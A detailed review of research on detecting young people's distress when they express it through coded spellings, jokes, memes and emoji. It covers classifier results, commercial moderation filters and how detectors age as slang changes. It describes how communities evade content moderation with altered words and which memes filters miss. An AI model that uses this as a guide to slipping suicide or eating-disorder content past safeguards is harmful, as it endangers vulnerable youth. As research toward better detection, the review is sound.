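Altered spelling is becoming a smaller part of the problem. According to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026), communities that promote eating disorders also use coded images and sounds, and a harmless reference can take on a new association after a cultural event. Filters can't find these references by correcting misspellings, because the image or song is unaltered.

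### Why people use coded terms

How people respond to a better detector depends on why they used the coded term in the first place.

The 19 TikTok creators altered words mainly to avoid moderation they considered unfair. People with this motive will look for a new term once the old one stops working. Many of the creators had already seen TikTok start detecting their substitutes, and one estimated that coded terms worked about 90% of the time. But the creators were aged 19 to 32, and many made videos about subjects such as sex education or LGBTQ life. Each had at least 14,000 followers, whereas a 14-year-old writing to a friend has no audience to lose. People also have to notice that a word has stopped working before they replace it, so a detector that quietly alters an assistant's reply would probably prompt less change than one that deletes posts.

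For teenagers hiding from parents rather than filters, it matters who receives the alert. They might not care if TikTok correctly interpreted a word, but would drop it as soon as a parent asked about it. Egypt Independent's report on Moreno's study notes that coded hashtags make it harder for parents to monitor what their children post, but this doesn't show that teenagers chose the hashtags for that purpose. If they did, a detector that alerts parents would push them towards new words or away from monitored channels.

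Belonging is a better-supported motive. A review, *Social Media Usage and Development of Psychiatric Disorders in Childhood and Adolescence*, reports that young people share pictures of self-injury on Instagram mostly for social reasons, such as needing a group that understands them. Like other slang, a coded term used to show belonging loses its value once outsiders pick it up. A detector could learn such a term unnoticed, without affecting its use, but a well-publicised guide for parents might end its use within weeks.

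Wanting to belong could explain why newcomers on Instagram used the strangest spellings and regulars gave them up, but not why people posting about the same subject on Twitter produced so few. The most likely explanation is that the ban created the need for new spellings and newcomers then used them to show commitment.

Other people want a gentler word. Aleksic says pupils write "unalive" because "suicide" sounds frightening, and compares it to older euphemisms such as "kick the bucket". Someone with this motive has no reason to switch words when detectors improve, so the word should last and a lexicon entry for it should stay useful for years. The use of "unalive" in school essays fits this explanation, although some pupils may simply be repeating the first word they learned.

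One person can have several of these motives, and different people can use the same word for different purposes. Martínez-Pastor and colleagues call their conclusions about motives tentative because they interviewed no users. A platform could learn more about motives by detecting a term for several months without visibly acting on it, then restricting it. If use fell only after the restriction and new variants appeared, evasion would be the better explanation. If use hardly changed, people probably used the word for other reasons.

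### Distress or familiarity with the rules

Many people use coded terms without being in distress. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle puts symbols and numbers into sensitive words so that TikTok will not suppress its news videos, according to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* examines altered captions in more than 200,000 Chinese-language videos that summarise films, where a disguised word for death probably describes the plot.

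In the Instagram data, by contrast, variant tags were associated with more talk of self-harm and suicide. The difference probably depends on who knows the term. Readers can infer something about the writer from a term that only a small community uses, but once everybody knows it, it mostly indicates the subject.

Suppose a closed community uses a new term in 500 messages a month, 200 of which express distress. A detector that flags the term has a precision of 40%. A year later the term is popular, and 1,000 of the 50,000 messages containing it each month express distress. The same rule now catches five times as many relevant messages, but its precision has fallen to 2%. Developers who wait until a term is popular before adding it will get this lower precision.

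Even when a reader knows that a coded term means self-harm, the person's intent is as unclear as if they had used the plain word. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram*, a scoping review, calls it highly problematic to separate suicidal from non-suicidal posts without knowing more about the people and their motives. In the TikTok sample, only 1.3% of posts explicitly asked for help, so the lack of a request is weak evidence that someone doesn't need help.

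The safest rule for a detector is to treat a coded term like the plain word it replaces. "I want to unalive myself" should get the same attention as "I want to kill myself", and a pupil's essay on Hamlet should get no more attention for using "unalive" than for using "kill".

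## Jokes, exaggeration and memes about suicide and depression

Even when a detector recognises every word in a message, it must also determine whether the writer means them literally. "I want to kill myself" can be a disclosure of suicidal thoughts or a complaint about a chemistry test.

Hyperbole is exaggeration not meant literally, such as "this homework is killing me". Irony means saying one thing and meaning another, often the opposite. *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok* describes a video with the cheerful heading "reasons why I'm still alive :)", followed by a black screen with no reasons on it. Dark humour jokes about a grim subject. In another video from the same analysis, a user marks suicide prevention month by showing that they would have missed getting cancer if they had died.

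A veiled disclosure is a true statement of distress presented as a joke so that the writer can take it back. Readers can often recognise hyperbole, irony and dark humour from the wording, but a veiled disclosure may be worded exactly like an ordinary joke. A detector that gets better at recognising jokes may therefore dismiss more veiled disclosures.

Four short messages show how much the wording can settle. All use "kms", a common abbreviation of "kill myself", or could do.

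"Missed the bus kms" is fairly easy to recognise as exaggeration because the reason the writer gives is much too small for the reaction. Bloom, Treves and colleagues list it as an example of hyperbole in *Identifying Suicide-Related Language in Smartphone Keyboard Entries Among High-Risk Adolescents*, which compared detectors on text that adolescents typed on their phones.

It is safer to read "thinking about kms" (killing myself) literally, because it comes with no trivial reason and people use "thinking about" to describe real suicidal thoughts. It could still be hyperbole if a friend had just asked how revision was going.

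"kms" on its own contains almost no information. The staff who labelled messages for Bloom and colleagues used it as their example of unclear meaning. About 5% of the entries they coded remained unclear, even though the staff could read what the adolescent had typed before and after.

The hardest case is a disclosure followed by "jk" (just kidding). Ali, Qadir and colleagues studied young people's private Instagram messages for *I'm gonna KMS* (2024). One 19-year-old told a friend that he would kill himself, then added "for legal reasons that's a joke". The friend told him he would have to go through them first. Both were probably joking, but a message like this would also be a good way to find out how a friend reacts to talk of suicide.

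Ali and colleagues also found that people who told someone else to kill themselves usually claimed to be kidding once the other person objected. "Jk" is therefore much better evidence of how writers now want a message to be taken than of what they originally meant. A "jk" in the same message may be part of the joke, while one sent after a worried reply may be an attempt to take the statement back. Neither study counted how often the retracted statement was true. Assistants have the same difficulty telling what a user meant when the user adds "I was joking lol".

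### What adolescents type on their phones

Bloom and colleagues collected text from three groups of young people whose phones recorded everything they typed, including searches and notes. The first group, aged 13 to 18 and from around New York and Pittsburgh, all had a depressive, anxiety or substance use disorder, and about two-thirds reported current active suicidal ideation. The second group, of the same age and from New York and Chicago, included people with current or past depression and healthy volunteers. These two groups typed more than 6 million entries. The third group had 30 participants, aged 8 to 16, whom researchers had first studied for depression in early childhood.

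The first test checked only whether a detector could recognise the subject of suicide, so jokes counted as relevant. Staff labelled 171,468 entries by 22 participants in the two older groups and found that 749 (0.44%) were related to suicide. The researchers had adapted existing lexicons by adding adolescents' slang and respellings. They compared these lexicons with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, prompted with instructions and eight labelled examples.

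The second test was harder. GPT-4o mini had to pick out entries in which adolescents sincerely described their own current suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

| Task | Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the entry about suicide? | Youth lexicon | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Is the entry about suicide? | GPT-4o mini | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Is it sincere, current and about the writer? | GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

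On the first task, the lexicon and the model each caught about 644 of the 749 relevant entries, but the lexicon raised about 490 false alarms and the model about 1,150. The detectors' mistakes included confusing general talk of death with talk of suicide. In the younger group, only 34 of 54,221 entries were relevant, and the lexicon's F1 fell to 0.40. The researchers did not test GPT-4o mini on this group's entries because the team holding the data lacked access to a suitably private version.

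The comparison gave the lexicon an advantage, because its developers had refined it on 12,000 other entries from the first group but used GPT-4o mini without adapting it. GPT-4o mini was also a small model when OpenAI released it in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. The result shows that a word list made for a particular group of teenagers can beat a cheap general-purpose model, but Bloom and colleagues warn against concluding that word lists beat language models in general. Twenty-two writers is also a small sample, especially as performance varied widely between them.

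### How often they were joking

The lexicon flagged 8,247 entries in the first group, and staff judged that 4,399 of them (53%) were about suicide. Staff then coded the content of these entries. An estimated 20.2% of them were jokes or hyperbole, and 14.5% were sincere statements of the writer's own active and current suicidal thoughts or behaviour, including requests for help. "Sincere" here means that the coder did not think the entry was a joke. No clinician had checked with the adolescent.

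These two categories cover only about a third of the entries. In the rest, adolescents wished they were dead without talking of killing themselves, recalled past attempts, comforted suicidal friends, repeated insults they had received or discussed television programmes. If a detector can only label entries "joking" or "suicidal", neither label will be correct for many of these.

The researchers also used odds ratios to compare adolescents with and without a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A ratio of 1 means both groups used a kind of language equally often. Because these entries are rare, a ratio of 2 means the group with a history used it roughly twice as often. The ratio was 3.27 for sincere statements of current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. For jokes and hyperbole it was 0.98, so adolescents with a suicidal history joked about suicide about as often as the others.

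The study does not show that the jokes are harmless. The 95% confidence interval for jokes runs from 0.59 to 1.64, so the data fit anything from about 40% less joking to about 60% more. All the adolescents in this comparison had a psychiatric disorder, so the study also can't show whether they joke about suicide more than healthy teenagers do.

A young person can have a history of suicidal thoughts without being in danger this week. An adolescent might make as many jokes as their peers over six months, but most of them in the days before a crisis. Bloom and colleagues did not test this, and they say nobody yet knows which kinds of suicidal language, if any, predict short-term risk.

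### A word list followed by a language model

A lexicon cannot distinguish "missed the bus kms" from "thinking about kms", so Bloom and colleagues tried adding a second stage. They gave GPT-4o mini each entry the lexicon flagged, along with up to 100 others that the same adolescent had typed within an hour before or after it. The model kept only the flagged entries it classified as sincere, current and about the writer.

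The model performed poorly on individual entries. It found 65% of the sincere statements among the flagged entries, and about two-thirds of the entries it kept were not sincere statements. If the lexicon catches 86% of sincere statements, the two stages together find about 56% (0.86 × 0.65).

The researchers say that the model struggled with the contrast between the bus message and "thinking about kms". Outdated vocabulary probably wasn't the main reason, because the adolescents typed these entries between 2018 and 2023 and the model's training text ran to October 2023. The model also had access to what the adolescent had typed nearby, but not to what anyone had written to them, which often makes a joke recognisable.

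The two-stage detector was nevertheless much better than the lexicon at distinguishing adolescents with a suicidal history from those without one. In the first group, the odds ratio between them rose from 1.33 for entries the lexicon flagged to 2.70 for those the model also kept. In the second group, it rose from 1.35 to 2.38. The detector's flags also tracked current suicidal ideation more closely than the lexicon's in the first group, but in the second group the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

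Despite its many mistakes, this stage can help because it removes a larger share of the irrelevant entries than of the relevant ones. Sincere statements made up perhaps 8% of what the lexicon flagged (14.5% of 53%) and 34% of what the model kept. Over thousands of entries, many of the errors average out and the difference between groups becomes clearer, which may be useful to a researcher comparing groups or a clinician following a patient over months. But someone who phoned a parent about a single message because the model kept it would still be wrong about two times in three.

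### Private conversations on Instagram

Instagram conversations include replies, which the phone keyboard data lacked. Ali and colleagues studied 32,055 private conversations that 195 Americans aged 13 to 21 donated between 2020 and mid-2022. They searched mainly for keywords and then read the results. "Unalive" produced no hits, which fits the idea that people writing privately to friends had little reason to evade TikTok's filters. The researchers found 1,224 relevant conversations by 151 participants and divided them into 2,019 exchanges, each covering one discussion of suicide or self-harm.

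In 460 exchanges (23%), the young people discussed their own experiences, and in 203 of these they disclosed imminent danger. Another 142 exchanges (7%) were about someone else. The remaining 1,417 (70%) used the language of suicide or self-harm in other ways: 1,209 were exaggeration, 50 were direct jokes about killing or hurting oneself, and 158 were general discussions of subjects such as prevention campaigns.

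Hyperbole and jokes therefore made up about 62% of the exchanges, compared with 20.2% in the phone study. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Ali and colleagues searched for words as general as "die" and "kill", so they included "that video is killing me" and "It's so hot, I'm dying!", which have little to do with suicide. The adolescents in the phone study also came largely from psychiatric clinics and emergency departments. Developers can't treat either percentage as the share of teenage suicide talk that is joking, because both depend on the word list and whose messages were sampled.

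Forty participants used language about suicide or self-harm only for hyperbole and humour, 13 used it only seriously, and 98 did both. Most of the participants who had serious conversations about suicide or self-harm therefore also exaggerated about it at other times. A detector that learned to ignore "kms" from a teenager who says it every day could miss the time they mean it.

Of the 1,209 exaggerations, 691 expressed frustration, stress about school or work, or physical discomfort, while only 68 expressed joy. "School gonna kill me next year" is not suicidal ideation, and a crisis line should not put it at the front of the queue, but an assistant could reasonably respond by asking about school.

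### Teaching a classifier the difference

In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the same 2,019 exchanges. The best, DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, was 99% accurate at identifying whether a message concerned suicide or self-harm at all.

The scores published for the other classifiers imply that about 40% of the test messages were relevant. At the phone study's base rate of 0.44%, DistilBERT's precision would fall from 99% to about 40%, though this estimate is uncertain because the published figures are rounded. When the researchers removed the telltale keywords, accuracy dropped to 88%. They had found most of the conversations by keyword, so the test is weak evidence about disclosures that avoid those words.

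DistilBERT then classified messages as disclosures about the writer ("self"), talk about other people ("other") or hyperbole. It was 89% accurate when given one message at a time and 91% accurate when given the whole exchange, typically 15 to 20 messages.

| Category | Recall, single message | Recall, whole exchange | F1, single message | F1, whole exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbole | 97% | 94% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
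| Other | 78% | 95% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Self | 73% | 79% | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The classifier improved mostly at recognising talk about other people. It still missed 21% of disclosures, the most important category, even when given the whole exchange. Of the 83 mistakes the paper lists, 39 were disclosures classified as hyperbole and 15 were hyperbole classified as disclosures.

Friends' replies helped with classification in some cases. The classifier labelled "And want to kill myself" as hyperbole when given the message alone, but changed its answer when also given the friend's reply, "No don't kill yourself". In another exchange, laughter showed that an apparent injury was a misunderstanding. Replies can also mislead. Ali and colleagues found that friends tended to ignore suicidal jokes because they thought them harmless, and a friend who mistakes a veiled disclosure for a joke will ignore it too.

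Qadir and colleagues report 1,262 self-disclosures and 498 cases of hyperbole in their text, but their table reverses these numbers. The table is almost certainly right. Ali and colleagues counted 1,259 cases of hyperbole and direct jokes, which is much closer to the table's 1,262 than to the text's 498. The published accuracy figures also support the table. Weighting the recall for each category by the table's class sizes gives an overall accuracy of about 89% for single messages and 90% for exchanges, close to the published 89% and 91%. The class sizes in the text would give 80% and 85%.

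With the table's class sizes, a program that called every exchange hyperbole would already be 63% accurate.

The test may also have been too easy. To get more training data, the researchers made altered copies of the exchanges by swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing, and translating text into German and back. If they split the data into training and test sets only after making the copies, the classifier could have trained on paraphrases of exchanges in the test set.

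The paper describes the test set as completely held out and says the copies were meant to enlarge the training set. But its table shows that self-disclosures exactly doubled, from 498 to 996, as did exchanges about others, from 259 to 518. Doubling only the training portion, 70% of the data, would have produced fewer. This suggests that the researchers copied everything before splitting the data, though the table could also be a loose summary. Until they clarify the order, the 91% figure is best treated as an upper estimate.

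The reliability of the labels is also uncertain, because nobody measured how well the two coders agreed on the three categories. They did agree well on which conversations were relevant (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One of the listed mistakes was a participant's message, "next week I'll continue to be dead", which was labelled "self". The classifier labelled it hyperbole, and it isn't clear that this was wrong. Each exchange could also have only one label, so no category was correct for a veiled disclosure, which is both a joke and a disclosure.

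Male participants used hyperbole more often than expected, and participants in the non-binary group were more likely to disclose their own experiences. These differences are weak evidence for giving a detector the writer's gender, because only 30 participants were male and the statistical test treated all 2,019 exchanges as independent, although some people contributed many. A detector that learned this pattern might also give less weight to a boy's disclosure because other boys were joking.

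### How memes carry meaning

A meme combines an image with a short caption, usually in a template that many people reuse with new words. The caption can seem harmless without the image. *Towards Identifying Fine-Grained Depression Symptoms from Memes* (Yadav, Caragea and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "These would give me a peaceful scene in a land of trouble". The caption could be about holiday photographs, but the picture shows that the writer is thinking of suicide.

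In other memes, the joke comes from combining two harmless things. *MAMA-Memeia! Multi-Aspect Multi-Agent Collaboration for Depressive Symptoms Identification in Memes* (Agarwal, Dhuler and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the writer decides it is time to sleep, and their brain, played by a puppy, holds up a DVD of the "Top 50 mistakes you've made". The researchers link it to sleep problems, low self-esteem, poor concentration and low mood, though the caption mentions none of these.

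A meme's template also affects its meaning. One popular format alternates between a panicking face and a calm one. "I won't die" expresses relief beside the calm face, but beside the panicking face it means the writer would rather die. Software that extracts only the words can't distinguish the two meanings.

Yadav and colleagues built the RESTORE dataset to test whether software could name the depressive symptoms in a meme. It has 9,837 memes and covers eight symptoms from the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Their best model reached an F1 of 65.01 out of 100. The researchers left out memes that matched none of the eight symptoms, so they tested only whether the model could identify which symptoms a meme showed. A platform would also have to detect whether a meme showed any symptoms at all.

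Some of the training labels were also poor. More than half the memes came from searches such as "eating disorder memes", and the search term became the label. Agarwal and colleagues later relabelled the test and validation sets, removed images that weren't memes (about 20% of the dataset) and dropped "lack of energy" because its training examples were unreliable. Scores on the old and new versions are therefore not comparable.

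Three language models labelled each meme in the corrected dataset separately, read one another's reasoning and then voted. One model started with instructions about depression, another with instructions about emotions and the third with instructions about cultural references. The method's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, was 7.55% higher than the previous best. The models were from 2024, so newer ones might do as well without the discussion.

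### Memes about suicide

Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of newer models in *FigSIM*. They collected memes posted between 2018 and 2022 on a Reddit forum for suicide memes, and labelled 1,049 of them. Only 146 had no metaphor, pun or irony. To understand most of the labelled memes, a reader needed both the image and the text.

The researchers rated severity with categories adapted from the Columbia scale. These ranged from no suicidal content, through a wish to be dead, suicidal ideation and planning, to attempts and death. Agreement between annotators was reasonable for severity (kappa 0.65) and lower for the type of figurative language (0.56). The researchers assumed that each meme was about the person who made it unless the content indicated otherwise. The labels therefore describe what a meme expresses and are not clinical judgements of the person who posted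 it.

Models given only the text scored a macro-F1 of about 50 for severity, and models given only the image scored about 27 at best. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 71.60, when given the text, the image and a few labelled examples. GPT-5-mini scored 67.41 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.51.

Chen and colleagues also tried two systems that other researchers had designed for memes about mental health. M3H, which adds information about figurative language and common sense, scored 61.47. The model from RESTORE scored 49.01, no better than reading the caption alone. The difference suggests that background knowledge helps, although the two systems differ in other ways. The test set had only 208 memes, all from one forum, so the systems didn't have to separate suicide memes from ordinary ones.

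The best model tended to rate the mildest memes as more serious than the annotators did, and memes about suicide planning or attempts as less serious. It underestimated severity more often when the meme was figurative. This happened even when a model had correctly recognised the irony or metaphor, so better detection of irony won't fix the problem by itself. It could make the problem worse if developers treat irony as a reason to lower the severity score.

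Commercial moderation filters had similar trouble. Chen and colleagues ran three of them on the memes and recorded how often each raised a flag for suicide or self-harm:

| Severity label | Azure AI Content Safety | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| Wish to be dead | 27% | 31% | 24% |
| Suicidal ideation | 62% | 39% | 48% |
| Planning | 56% | 51% | 50% |
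| Attempts | 66% | 43% | 58% |

Azure's filter flagged memes expressing a wish to be dead slightly less often than memes with no suicidal severity. At the same severity, it tended to give figurative memes lower scores than literal ones. Leaving a meme unflagged was not always a mistake, since these filters are designed to find harmful content and the researchers had not labelled which memes were harmful. But a platform that relied on such a filter to find young people in distress would miss most memes about passive suicidal ideation.

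Memes also use figurative language other than irony. One dataset analysed in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026) labels six kinds, including exaggeration, allusion and contrast. Both that analysis and RESTORE left out memes without readable text, so neither would have included a reaction image that friends understand without a caption.

### Who likes depressive memes

Sharing a depressive meme might be a sign of distress if people in distress enjoy these memes more than others do. In *Exploratory study on the role of emotion regulation*, Akram, Drabble and colleagues (2020) asked 43 people with marked depressive symptoms and 56 with few or none to rate 16 depressive memes and 16 ordinary ones from 1 to 5. The group with marked symptoms found the depressive memes funnier than the other group did (3.81 against 2.78) and was more willing to share them (3.17 against 2.01). The two groups' ratings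 of the ordinary memes hardly differed.

They also found the depressive memes more relatable. Their average was 3.08 in the paper's table and 3.80 in its text, both clearly higher than the other group's 1.94.

These differences are large for a psychology study but small for a tool meant to detect depression. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the depressed group would find the memes funnier than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure overstates how well the ratings would separate people in general, because the researchers left out the 55 people with scores in between. The participants were all adults and rated memes in a survey instead of choosing what to post.

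Akram and colleagues suggest that the memes may help people with depression by making light of a bad experience and showing them that others share it, but there is little evidence for this. When asked whether the memes would make a person with depression feel good, the depressed group gave an average rating of 2.79, below the midpoint of the scale. The researchers did not measure anyone's mood before and after seeing the memes. In a follow-up study, Akram and Gardner found a similar pattern of ratings and linked the differences in how funny, relatable and shareable people found the memes to self-defeating humour, the habit of making oneself the butt of the joke.

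The phone study found no clear link between joking about suicide and a suicidal history, but it looked at different behaviour. "Kms" has become such an ordinary complaint that you can infer little about someone who uses it. Sharing a meme about being unable to get out of bed is a more specific choice, and people who have had that experience seem more likely to make it. The studies also used different comparison groups. Akram and colleagues compared depressed people with people who had few symptoms, while everyone in the phone comparison had a psychiatric disorder.

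### Emoji

Emoji can show whether a message is a joke, but only if the detector accounts for how the writer uses them. Many teenagers use a skull emoji to mean that something was so funny they "died" laughing. A detector that associates skulls with death would rate "my brother just fell in the pool" as more worrying with a skull after it than without one.

Ordinary text processing can make this worse. Qadir and colleagues converted emoji into words to preserve emotional cues, but the skull emoji's standard name is "skull", so the conversion loses its use as a sign of laughter. They also removed punctuation, which would delete the typed smile from the heading "reasons why I'm still alive :)", where it is the clearest sign of irony.

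Bloom and colleagues tried adding an optional list of emoji that might relate to suicide, found that it did not improve the lexicon, and left it out. They tested the list as a whole, so a few of the emoji may have been useful while others caused false alarms. Neither study tracked how the meaning of an emoji changes over time. A skull can mean death as well as laughter, and a teenager who has just written that they want to die might add one in either sense.

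## How detectors age, and what mental health datasets show

If teenagers use the skull emoji for laughter more often each year, an unchanged detector trained on older messages will raise more false alarms each year. A change over time in the data a detector receives is called drift, and it can make the detector less accurate.

### Three kinds of drift

Let x stand for a message and y for whether it is truly relevant. During training, a detector sees many examples of both and learns to estimate P(y|x), the probability that a message with a given wording is relevant. Three quantities can drift:

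- P(x) is how often each kind of message occurs. It changes when teenagers begin to write "unalive" where they used to write "kill". The new wording means the same as the old, but a detector that has never met the word has little to go on.
- P(y) is the base rate. It rises if more pupils are in distress during exams, even if they all write as they did before.
- P(y|x) changes when the same wording becomes better or worse evidence of distress. It falls when a small community's coded term becomes popular and most of the people writing it are no longer in distress.

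Statisticians call a change in P(x) covariate shift, a change in P(y) prior shift and a change in P(y|x) concept drift. The three often occur together. Suppose a detector correctly gives "I can't do this anymore" a 50% chance of being relevant when 0.4% of all messages are relevant. After the exams, the base rate halves to 0.2%, while distressed pupils and the rest each write as they did before. The right figure for that sentence is now lower:

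new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

The old odds were 1 to 1, so the new odds are about 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. The words haven't changed meaning, but a larger share of the pupils writing them are now just tired of revision.

A developer can notice a change in P(x) without any labels, for example by counting words that never appeared in the training text. A change in P(y|x) is harder to notice because the messages look the same. Someone who knows what the writers meant has to identify the labels that are now wrong.

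### When the person changes

A girl who writes "I want to die" in March and "I'm doing so much better" in June has changed, though each phrase still means what it did in March. A detector should classify her two messages differently, and it can do that without retraining.

Some research on change over time examines changes in individual people. Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues (2021) use "drift" in *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality* to mean the way a person's suicide risk rises and falls after a bereavement or job loss. They labelled 448 Reddit users by severity and compared a model that read each user's posts in order with one that pooled them.

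They scored both methods by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen relevant case above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reading a user's posts in order worked better for recognising suicidal ideation and people offering support (0.78), while pooling them worked better for suicidal behaviour and attempts (0.64). The posts ran from 2005 to 2016, but the study did not compare language from different years.

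When researchers label whole accounts, they mix up changes in a user's language with changes in her mental health. If a user announced a depression diagnosis in 2015 and a detector does badly on her posts from 2020, her vocabulary may have changed or she may have recovered.

In *RSDD-Time*, MacAvaney, Desmet and colleagues (2018) checked how current such announcements are. At least two annotators read each of 598 Reddit posts that a search had picked out as reporting a diagnosis of depression. They judged the depression current or probably current in 318 posts (53%) and past or probably past in 55 (9%), counting depression fully under control with medication as past. They couldn't tell for the other 225 (38%).

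The annotators could date the diagnosis in only 190 posts. It was more than three years earlier in 97 of those and within the last two months in 27. A 19-year-old who mentions being diagnosed at 14 would go into a dataset as a depressed user, along with everything else she has posted.

Annotators agreed only moderately on whether the depression was current (a weighted kappa of 0.41). The best simple classifiers reached a macro-F1 of 0.44 for whether it was current and 0.46 for how recent the diagnosis was. Today's language models would probably do better, but they could not extract a date if the writer didn't give one.

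### How to measure ageing

Researchers measure how a detector ages by training it on messages from one period and testing it on messages from later ones. Many published scores come from an easier test, in which researchers shuffle all their messages and set some aside at random for testing. The detector has then trained on slang from every year in the test, so the score measures how well it performs when its training data is fully up to date.

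A detector may score lower on later messages because it has aged or because those messages are harder. Suppose a detector trained on messages from 2020 has an F1 of 0.80 on other messages from 2020, and 0.70 on messages from 2024. To find out why, the researchers should train a new detector on the same number of messages from 2024. If the new detector scores 0.80 on other messages from 2024, the old one has aged. If it scores 0.71, most of the fall has another cause, such as more irony or poorer labels.

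Several other things can look like ageing in a detector. If a celebrity dies by suicide during the test period, the test data fills with posts passing on the news. Platforms also change their rules. When Instagram restricted eating disorder hashtags, users responded with hundreds of new spellings. That was real drift, but a developer who measured it in 2012 would have badly overestimated how much change to expect in an ordinary year.

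Choosing which users to study is harder. If researchers follow the same 16-year-olds for six years, they end up studying 22-year-olds. If people mostly keep the slang of their youth, such a study will underestimate how much slang changes in a school, where new pupils keep replacing older ones. Sampling new 16-year-olds each time avoids that problem, but the groups may differ in how many people are distressed and how openly they talk about it.

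Annotators can also add errors by misreading older messages. A team that labels all the messages in 2024 will read those from 2018 with 2024's slang in mind.

### How recall can fall unnoticed

An invented example shows what ageing could do to a detector. Suppose 70% of relevant messages use stable wording such as "I want to die", and the detector catches 90% of them. The other 30% use slang. The detector catches 80% of those at first, but the share halves every two years as teenagers replace the words. After t years:

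overall recall = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 2^(−t/2)

| Years since training | Recall on stable wording | Recall on slang | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% | 87% |
| 2 | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| 4 | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| 6 | 90% | 10% | 66% |

Overall recall can't fall below 63%, because the detector catches that share of relevant messages through stable wording alone. Recall therefore seems to stop falling just when the detector has lost nearly all the slang. After four years it misses 310 of every 1,000 relevant messages, and 240 of those use slang. The decline almost entirely affects teenagers who don't state their distress plainly.

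An operator could easily miss this. If 95% of the relevant messages in the operator's test set use stable wording, measured recall falls only from 89.5% to 86.5% in four years. Precision would also change little. If a school system scans 100,000 messages, of which 400 are relevant, and the number of false alarms stays at 299, its precision would fall from 54% to 48% over the four years. A counsellor who sees only flagged messages would see a slightly larger share of false alarms, but none of the 72 relevant messages that the detector used to catch and now misses.

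The numbers in this example are made up. Nobody has measured how quickly detectors get worse at recognising young people's slang for distress, and the true decline could be much slower than shown here. The example also assumes that slang makes up a constant share of relevant messages and that no new slang resembles the old.

### What the shared tasks test

Research competitions are the obvious place to look for real measurements. CLPsych, the workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, has run since 2014. It regularly holds a shared task, in which teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them on the same data.

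| Year | What systems had to do | What changes with time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Identify Twitter users who had reported depression or post-traumatic stress disorder | Nothing, but other researchers later followed these users |
| 2016, 2017 | Sort posts on a youth forum by how urgently a moderator should read them | The year of the task |
| 2018 | Predict psychological health from childhood essays | The writer's life after the essay |
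| 2019 | Rate the suicide risk of Reddit users | Nothing |
| 2021 | Predict suicide attempts from earlier tweets | The time left before an attempt |
| 2022 | Find the points at which a user's mood changes | The user's state |
| 2024 | Find the passages that show a user's suicide risk | Nothing |
| 2025, 2026 | Describe how a user's mental state changes across posts | The user's state |

Judging by their stated aims, none of these tasks was designed to test whether a system trained on one year's language still works on a later year's.

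The 2016 and 2017 tasks come closest to the problem of teenage slang because they used posts from ReachOut, an Australian forum where young people discuss their mental health. Running the same task on the same forum in both years could show how detectors age, but the decline over one year may be too small to detect. In the invented example above, overall recall would fall from 87% to 80% in the first year. With 100 relevant posts in the test set, chance alone could move a recall of 80% by about eight points either way, so organisers could easily miss a real decline of that size.

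The 2018 task covered by far the longest period. Systems had to predict adults' psychological distress from essays they had written as 11-year-olds in Britain in 1969. Because all the essays came from the same year, the task didn't test whether systems could handle changing vocabulary, and one that did well might still not understand a child writing today.

The later tasks focus on change within a person. *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (2022), which introduced the type of task CLPsych used that year, looks for points where a user's mood shifts suddenly or builds gradually. It treats detecting changes in word meaning as a separate, related task.

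*Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, capturing how users' mental health changes across a timeline of posts. For 2026, CLPsych asked teams to identify what in those posts leads up to a change. These tasks are useful for an assistant that talks to the same teenager for months, but if the posts were from last decade, a system could do well on all of them with last decade's vocabulary.

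Another series of competitions, eRisk, is explicitly about early detection, but "early" refers to the user's own history. In the 2026 edition, messages arrive one after another and systems have to balance timeliness against accuracy when predicting depression, according to CLEF eRisk's *Call for Participation*. One of the error measures that eRisk has used shows what this means. A correct alert after k posts has a cost of:

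cost = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o))

The organisers choose o, the point at which an alert starts to count as late. If o is 50, a correct alert after 40 posts carries almost no penalty, while one after 60 posts carries nearly the same penalty as missing the user altogether. The formula does not include the calendar date, so a system could raise every alert within ten posts and still be five years behind on slang.

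### Following the same Twitter users to 2021

The most direct test of ageing, *Then and Now* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022), followed up Twitter users in the 2015 CLPsych dataset who had reported a diagnosis of depression, along with control users of similar estimated age and gender. Harrigian and Dredze updated the records of 444 of the 477 users in the depression group but only 172 of the 872 controls, for reasons they couldn't fully explain.

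They divided the tweets into three periods and trained a separate classifier on each. The classifiers gave every word a weight and added the weights up over 250 randomly chosen tweets per user. The researchers had first removed retweets and tweets containing mental health keywords, because users who have announced a diagnosis are otherwise too easy to spot. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits of the users and reported the average AUC:

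| Trained on | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

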